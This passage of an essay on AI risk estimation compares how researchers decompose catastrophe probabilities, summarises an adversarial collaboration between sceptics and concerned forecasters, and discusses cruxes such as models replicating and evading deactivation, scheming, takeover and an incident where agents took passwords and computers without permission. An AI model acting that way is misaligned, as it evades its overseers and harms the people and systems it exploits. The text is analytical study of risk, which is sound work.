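The objection that AI systems only answer questions and don't pursue goals was reasonable in 2022, when Grace described her scenarios, but it isn't now. Theories that predict bad aims by counting how many possible aims are bad should also stop influencing estimates, since researchers now have agents to examine. Two researchers who once agreed on a 10% chance of conflicting goals may therefore have to give different estimates.

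Suppose one of them gave very capable systems a 20% chance of being persistent and, if they were, a 50% chance of having stable aims that conflict with ours. The other gave 80% and 12.5%, so both products are 10%. If each updates the first figure in response to the attack, using the same 20% and 1% as before, and leaves the second unchanged, their results differ considerably.

| | Persistent | Conflicting aims, if persistent | Conflicting goals | Total |
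|---|---|---|---|---|
| First researcher, before the attack | 20% | 50% | 10% | 11.8% |
| First researcher, after | 83% | 50% | 42% | 17.1% |
| Second researcher, before the attack | 80% | 12.5% | 10% | 11.8% |
| Second researcher, after | 99% | 12.5% | 12% | 12.2% |

A reader given the 10% figure should therefore ask when the researcher arrived at it and which claim they doubted. If the figure is still based on doubts about stable aims, and the reader accepts it, the invented total falls from 18.5% to 11.8%.

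Most of what remains comes from the other two routes, neither of which needs systems with aims of their own. Even lowering conflicting goals to 0.1% would leave the total at 10.1%. (That would also misuse Belrose and Pope's figure, which is for scheming that arises spontaneously. A system could have bad aims without hiding them, or because somebody gave it those aims on purpose.)

The objection reduces an estimate based on takeover alone by a far larger proportion, because no other route contributes to the total. Lowering the probability of conflicting goals from 50% to 10% cuts the takeover route from 9.6% to 1.9%. Likewise, if the researcher's objection cut Carlsmith's third premise from 40% to 8%, his total would fall from 5.1% to 1.0%.

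Obedient systems are also useful to people with bad intentions, especially if the systems can work for days and organise hundreds of others. A reader who accepts the 10% for conflicting goals but raises the estimate for misuse and seizure of power by people from 5% to 7% gets a total of 13.2%.

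## Why specialists and generalists often fail to move each other

In the last three sections, a reader listened to a specialist, changed a number and recalculated. Arguments between people with opposed estimates seldom go so smoothly. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The institute published the results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues.

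### Eight weeks of argument

The institute recruited eleven sceptics, who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and eleven concerned participants, whom it expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. So the sceptics were mostly generalists, and the worried participants were specialists. This is the reverse of a roboticist or an economist objecting to a generalist's case for catastrophe.

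The participants read background material, argued on an online forum and held moderated video calls in pairs. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. A permanent loss of control that left a large population alive and prosperous didn't count.

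| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The concerned group's median estimate started 250 times as high as the sceptics' and finished about 170 times as high. Little of even this small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three said they did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI. GPT-4 had just been released, and regulators were beginning to pay attention. A fourth had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that fell short of it, a fifth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, and the sixth gave no reason. The sceptics' median rose slightly, while their mean fell.

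An earlier and larger tournament ended the same way. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters had four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side materially changed the other's views. Some critics thought the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for AI risk.

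The later project makes that explanation less likely. At the end, each side listed the best arguments for both positions, and the lists mostly matched. Both sides said, for example, that the sceptics doubted theoretical arguments without real cases behind them and thought killing everyone would be hard. Both also said that the concerned group thought alignment was difficult and that competition would make developers careless. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the concerned group's list included the claim that survival requires many things to go right, but the sceptics' list of concerned arguments did not. That may not be a serious misunderstanding, because Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one concerned participant who made the point.

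Academics who try this kind of collaboration report somewhat more movement. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of responses were that beliefs had changed, 24% that they had not and 41% that it was complicated. But those scholars could usually run an experiment together, which isn't possible for forecasts about the year 2100.

### How to measure a crux

The participants also looked for cruxes, which in this project were questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change somebody's estimate for 2100. They and the organisers proposed about 250 and made forecasts on the most promising. For each one, a participant gave the probability that the answer would be yes and the probability of catastrophe if it was. Together with the participant's present estimate, these figures determine the probability of catastrophe if the answer is no.

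Suppose Alice puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI systems will learn to copy themselves and avoid shutdown by 2030, and she would raise her estimate to 28% if they did. To be consistent, she must lower it to about 15.7% if they don't. A good crux for Alice is a question whose answer could change her estimate a lot in at least one direction and isn't too unlikely to do so. Rosenberg and colleagues call this the value of information, and measure it on a logarithmic scale so that a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% isn't treated as negligible next to one from 15% to 18%.

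A second measure, the value of discrimination, is how much closer two people would expect their estimates to be once they knew the answer to a question. One of the best questions by this measure was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can devise ways to replicate on their own, acquire resources and evade deactivation. The typical pair for this question was a sceptic, alias Blake, and a concerned participant, alias Yael.

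| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR finds this | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Catastrophe, if METR does | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Catastrophe, if METR doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Rosenberg and colleagues weighted the last two gaps using a compromise between the pair's probabilities for the finding. This compromise, the geometric mean of their odds, gives 22.17%. They report that the gap should shrink by 5.35%, to 21.48 points. Weighting the two gaps directly gives about 21.7 points, a fall of 4.6%. The results probably differ because their percentage comes from a logarithmic measure of disagreement.

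The 5% also depends on the compromise. The expected gap doesn't shrink at all on Yael's figures, because nobody can expect evidence to move their own estimate in a particular direction. If Blake's 15% is right, the gap should fall to about 20.9 points. Their estimates would move closer mainly because Yael thinks a bad result is more likely than Blake does, and would have to give a lower estimate if it never arrived. Blake's estimate would hardly change in either case.

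Someone with a very low estimate can't expect to move far. A person at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance of seeing evidence that would raise their estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of 1% accounts for the whole 0.1%. So the small expected changes among the sceptics aren't evidence of stubbornness. The median sceptic would have gone from 0.1% to 1%, a tenfold increase, if METR made its finding, but gave the finding only a 1% chance.

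### What the two groups disagreed about

The two groups agreed about the first step. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The median estimate of the chance that an AI system would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.02% among sceptics and 12% among concerned participants.

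Part of the disagreement is about dates. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force determining the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Some sceptics thought that a long tail of important tasks would still need people and that, as the roboticists say, physical abilities would lag behind cognitive ones. The median sceptic also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

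Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, AI causing the population to halve, and average human well-being falling below four out of ten.

| Period | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Whole period | 40% | 30% |

The other rows don't add up to the last one because the figures are medians. Much of what the institute presents as long-term agreement comes from the wider definition. For the period before 2100, the concerned group's median for these outcomes was already less than five times the sceptics', compared with about 170 times for existential catastrophe. For a large drop in well-being through people's misuse of AI, the sceptics gave the higher figure, 4% against the concerned group's 2%.

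A definition that included permanent loss of control might also narrow the gap. Only three of the eleven sceptics said AI would never displace humans as the main force, so most seem to think it will probably happen eventually. But some participants didn't consider displacement a bad outcome, and it needn't be permanent.

The groups also started from different background estimates. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned participants thought of large mammals, many of which died out after humans reached their continents. Refuting or defending a step doesn't change either estimate.

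Finally, the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about what this shows. One said it is a general difference in outlook only if the concerned participants reason this way about other subjects too, and that otherwise it may be special pleading. Another thought the position requires such arguments, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the past. A third accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong, even when there is a good reason to make them. The third reader seems right that needing such arguments doesn't make them more reliable, though the past is also a weak guide here.

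### Evidence that moves only one side

For each group, the most informative question about 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would change their estimates if the median superforecaster's estimate of extinction risk rose to at least 5%. The concerned group's median would fall from 25% to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates. The same result wouldn't change the median sceptic's estimate. One sceptic explained that these researchers hadn't been convincing so far, so a change in their views need not be convincing either.

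Both groups gave a 5% chance that by 2030 most people who had thought carefully about the alignment problem would accept a theoretical solution to it, but they disagreed about how much this would reduce the risk of catastrophe. The concerned median would fall to 2%, while the sceptical median would stay at 0.10%. Similarly, a sceptic with the alias Flint gave a 75% chance that an AI system would be able to assemble a detailed model car by 2030, but would stay at 1.1% for catastrophe whether it could or not. A roboticist who changed Flint's mind about the model car would therefore not change Flint's estimate of catastrophe.

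People can also agree that a piece of evidence matters but disagree about whether it makes catastrophe more or less likely. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2%. Across both groups, ten participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it less likely and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw it as a sign that people could control powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was close. Economists and AI researchers could therefore argue about growth without learning what either side would conclude from it.

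Most of the 2030 questions are still open. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face bears on the METR question because the agents acquired passwords and computers without permission, but it doesn't settle the question, which also requires that models can replicate and evade deactivation. In the earlier tournament, the superforecasters expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts expected it in 2030, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The institute leaves open how much a better record on such questions should raise our trust in someone's estimate for 2100.

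### Different ideas behind the same words

In 2023, the psychologist Kerem Oktar and colleagues distinguished two kinds of disagreement. People may judge the same thing differently, or they may have different ideas of what they are judging. More evidence can help with the first kind, but with the second, people may just talk past each other about the new evidence too.

Even carefully written questions can be read in different ways. A reader on LessWrong, responding to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the study, couldn't tell how demanding the METR question was. A system might count as hard to deactivate if its other copies can start replacements automatically, or only if it can break into secure computing clusters and run across them. The reader thought the second would take a team of human engineers. Two people might answer 5% and 40% because they read the question differently,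 even if they agree entirely about what AI systems will be able to do.

The METR question appeared twice in the study with slightly different wording, once as a ten-minute forecast and once with about an hour allowed. The concerned group's median probability for the finding was 40% in the short version and 25% in the long one. The sceptics gave 1% both times, but their median estimate of catastrophe if METR made the finding was 0.25% in the short version and 1% in the long one. Either the wording or the extra thought greatly changed the answers of people who had been discussing the subject for weeks.

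### Unfamiliarity with the arguments

Another explanation is that specialists reject a case they don't know. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those he had emailed. He asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding shutdown. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (His abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which understates how many had.)

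The experts who knew the concepts tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than disagreement, but the evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came from an AI safety fellowship.

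Field also randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts. Three were warnings about technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. None clearly changed people's views. A few minutes of reading is a poor test, but the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent a median of 80 hours and changed their views hardly more. Most of those sceptics weren't machine-learning researchers, so Field could still be right about some of his respondents. It seems reasonable to ask whether a specialist knows the argument for a step before giving their objection full weight, but not to expect an explanation to remove the objection. Besides, 51% of Field's respondents agreed that advanced AI systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control, though most respondents barely knew the term for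 the idea.

### Different standards of proof

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen complained that he could find many models of pandemics and climate change, but none of existential risk from AI. One could reply with Barrett and Baum's fault tree or Carlsmith's six premises. These would probably not satisfy an economist, because the author supplies the probabilities, whereas in an economic model behaviour follows from assumptions about what people want and can do. Thompson's model of a superintelligence that wants zinc is closer to what Cowen asked for, but it doesn't estimate how likely such a system is.

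Asking for a model is a reasonable way to find hidden assumptions. Writing down a model of trade, for example, shows that the result depends on whether the AI system wants people's work or their land. But the lack of a model is a reason to trust the argument less, which moves the reader's estimate back towards a background estimate, not towards zero. Someone who thinks only published models count as evidence and someone who is content with a plausible story will keep disagreeing until they notice that they disagree about what counts as evidence.

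### What each side hears

A roboticist who says that an AI system could not act in the physical world may mean only that one step is unlikely. A generalist who believes the risk is serious may take this to mean that the risk is zero, and reply that catastrophe could happen in other ways. The roboticist then takes the reply to mean that thirty years' experience with robots counts for nothing. Both would be mistaken in the invented example, because the objection lowers the total risk estimate but leaves most of it.

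The label "sceptic" makes the first mistake more likely. Several sceptics in the collaboration called the risk far too high, and one said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%. These sceptics disagree with the concerned group about the probability of catastrophe, but they may agree about what to do.

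Personal irritation doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. Seven of the eleven sceptics were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied, while six of the concerned participants were satisfied and three were dissatisfied. Participants on both sides complained, though, that the others had misunderstood them or had their facts wrong.

### When an objection works

Objections do sometimes change an estimate, most easily when the estimate comes from a model that other people can run. AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, rested partly on a forecast of when AI systems would outdo the best human programmers. In June of that year titotal criticised the model behind the forecast. One version of it extrapolated the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, and let each doubling of that length take 10% less time than the one before. If the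 first doubling takes D months, all the doublings that will ever happen take

D × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10D months.

If the first doubling takes four and a half months, task length becomes infinite in under four years, whether AI systems start with one-minute or one-hour tasks. The current abilities of AI systems therefore had surprisingly little influence on the predicted date. Lifland, who helped build the model, accepted some of titotal's criticisms and corrected the model, but defended the general approach.

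The AI Futures Project has since replaced the model and revised its dates again, so titotal's criticism doesn't explain every later change. Isolating the effect of an objection requires rerunning the old model with only the criticised part changed. A change of a year or two in the date should barely lower an estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2070.

### A procedure for an exchange

A roboticist and a generalist who want to do better should first agree on a wording of the step that both would use to judge whether it had come true. "AI can act in the physical world" is too vague, because it could refer to a robot that folds laundry or to a system that pays people to work for it. In the invented example, the step is that a very capable AI system whose goals conflict with people's, and which has something to gain from seizing control, has the physical means to do so.

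The generalist then asks for the probability of the step given those earlier conditions. The roboticist has never seen such a system, so may find this hard to answer and be reluctant to invent a number. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that a single probability doesn't always suit this kind of ignorance. If a die has a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen, the probability of rolling a star could be anywhere from 1/6 to 4/6. The roboticist could likewise give the lowest and highest probabilities that the evidence allows, and the generalist can use both in the calculation.

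They should also ask each other how their estimates for the step affect their totals. The roboticist might give the step 10%, accept the rest of the generalist's figures and arrive at a total of 12.9%. If the roboticist's total is 1% instead, the two disagree about something other than robots, and should find out what it is before arguing further about robot hands. If the roboticist's total would stay the same even if the step were certain, as with Flint and the model car, they are arguing about the wrong step.

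Before they discuss the evidence, the roboticist and the generalist each write down what would change their mind. For example, they might ask whether by 2030 robots with jointed hands will work for a month in an ordinary factory without human help. The roboticist gives this a 20% chance and the generalist 40%. Each also states the probability they would give to physical means if this happens, and works out the probability they must give if it doesn't.

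| | Now | If the robots manage it | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical means, roboticist | 10% | 30% | 5% |
| Physical means, generalist | 30% | 45% | 20% |
| Total, roboticist | 12.9% | 18.5% | 11.5% |
| Total, generalist | 18.5% | 22.7% | 15.7% |

The gap between their totals would shrink from 5.6 points to 4.2 whichever way the question turned out. These figures are invented, and the adversarial collaboration suggests that real cruxes are much weaker. But working out the last column is useful even for a weak crux, because each of them then knows how far they must move if the robots fail.

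The roboticist and the generalist should choose a judge they both trust, since each group in the collaboration cared most about the opinions of its own peers. They should also keep a record of what they wrote beforehand. In 2030 the roboticist may feel that a month in a factory was never much of a test, or the generalist may feel that the robots nearly passed it, and the record will show whether they thought so at the time.
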